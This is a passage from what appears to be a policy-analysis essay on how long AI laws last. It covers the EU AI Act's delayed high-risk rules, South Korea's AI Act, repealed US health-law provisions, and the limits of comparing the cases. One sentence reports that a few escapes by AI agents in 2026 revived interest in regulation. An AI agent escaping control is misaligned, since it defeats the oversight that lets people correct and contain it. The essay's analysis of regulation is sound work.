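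The EU kept its timetable for enforcing strict rules against the richest AI companies, which suggests that light duties are not the only ones that last. The number of businesses affected may matter more than the size of the fine. The high-risk rules cover very many European businesses, and the technical standards meant to help them comply were late. The general-purpose rules fall mainly on a small group of developers, most of them foreign. South Korea's ministry similarly narrowed the rules for ordinary businesses more than the duty on frontier models.

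Postponing the high-risk rules required another EU law, so supporters of a delay had to win votes for it. The duties still exist, with new starting dates, which leaves them in a much better position than Canada's lapsed bill or Australia's abandoned guardrails.

But a delay can weaken a law even if the text stays the same. Maltzman and Shipan point out in their project description on Grantome that companies won't invest in compliance if they expect a law to change. Companies that prepared early for August 2026 have now spent money sooner than they needed to, and others have learned that they can benefit from waiting. If few companies invest, the law gains fewer of the supporters that Patashnik considers important, and a second delay becomes easier.

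A postponed measure may never take effect. Economists hoped that the "Cadillac tax" on expensive insurance plans, part of the American health law, would help control costs, but Congress postponed it twice and then repealed it before anyone had paid it. Scheffler describes several important provisions of the same law that disappeared, some of them without ever taking effect and with surprisingly little fuss. It is too early to tell whether the EU's delay will also end in repeal, but it may turn out to be only a delay, particularly if the missing standards were the real obstacle.

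Some parts of a law as long as the EU AI Act can last longer than others, so it makes more sense to judge each part separately. The Act's rules on general-purpose models are in force, while most of its high-risk rules are delayed. A country could also keep an AI act for decades after dropping the part that dealt with catastrophic risk.

### How far the cases can settle the question

South Korea's Act is a statute, it had support from both main parties, its duties are light, and it benefits an organized industry. It is the only national law that binds frontier developers, and four of the five explanations fit it, so these cases cannot establish which of the four mattered most. A second law with a different combination, such as heavy duties and no help for industry, would be much more informative than another bill that never gets a vote.

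The cases are also recent. South Korea's Act passed less than two years ago. At the rate Berry, Burden and Howell found for American programs, a program has about a 98% chance of avoiding termination for two years (0.99^2), so the Act would probably still exist even if there were nothing special about it. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from another country and cover programs of every kind, including many that hand out money. A regulation with powerful opponents might do worse.

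The cases are also not independent of each other. Trump's victory in 2024 affected measures in the United States and Britain, and the failures in Canada and Britain weakened Australia's case for its guardrails. In 2026 the same few escapes by AI agents revived interest in regulation in several countries. Six of the ten cases took place in the U.S. Congress under the same sixty-vote rule, so they are more like repeated attempts at one problem than six separate tests.

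State and federal measures in the United States continue to affect each other. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats took full control of six more state governments in November 2026, and they think states may act faster than Congress. If those six states pass their own frontier AI laws, companies may accept stricter federal duties in exchange for a single national law.
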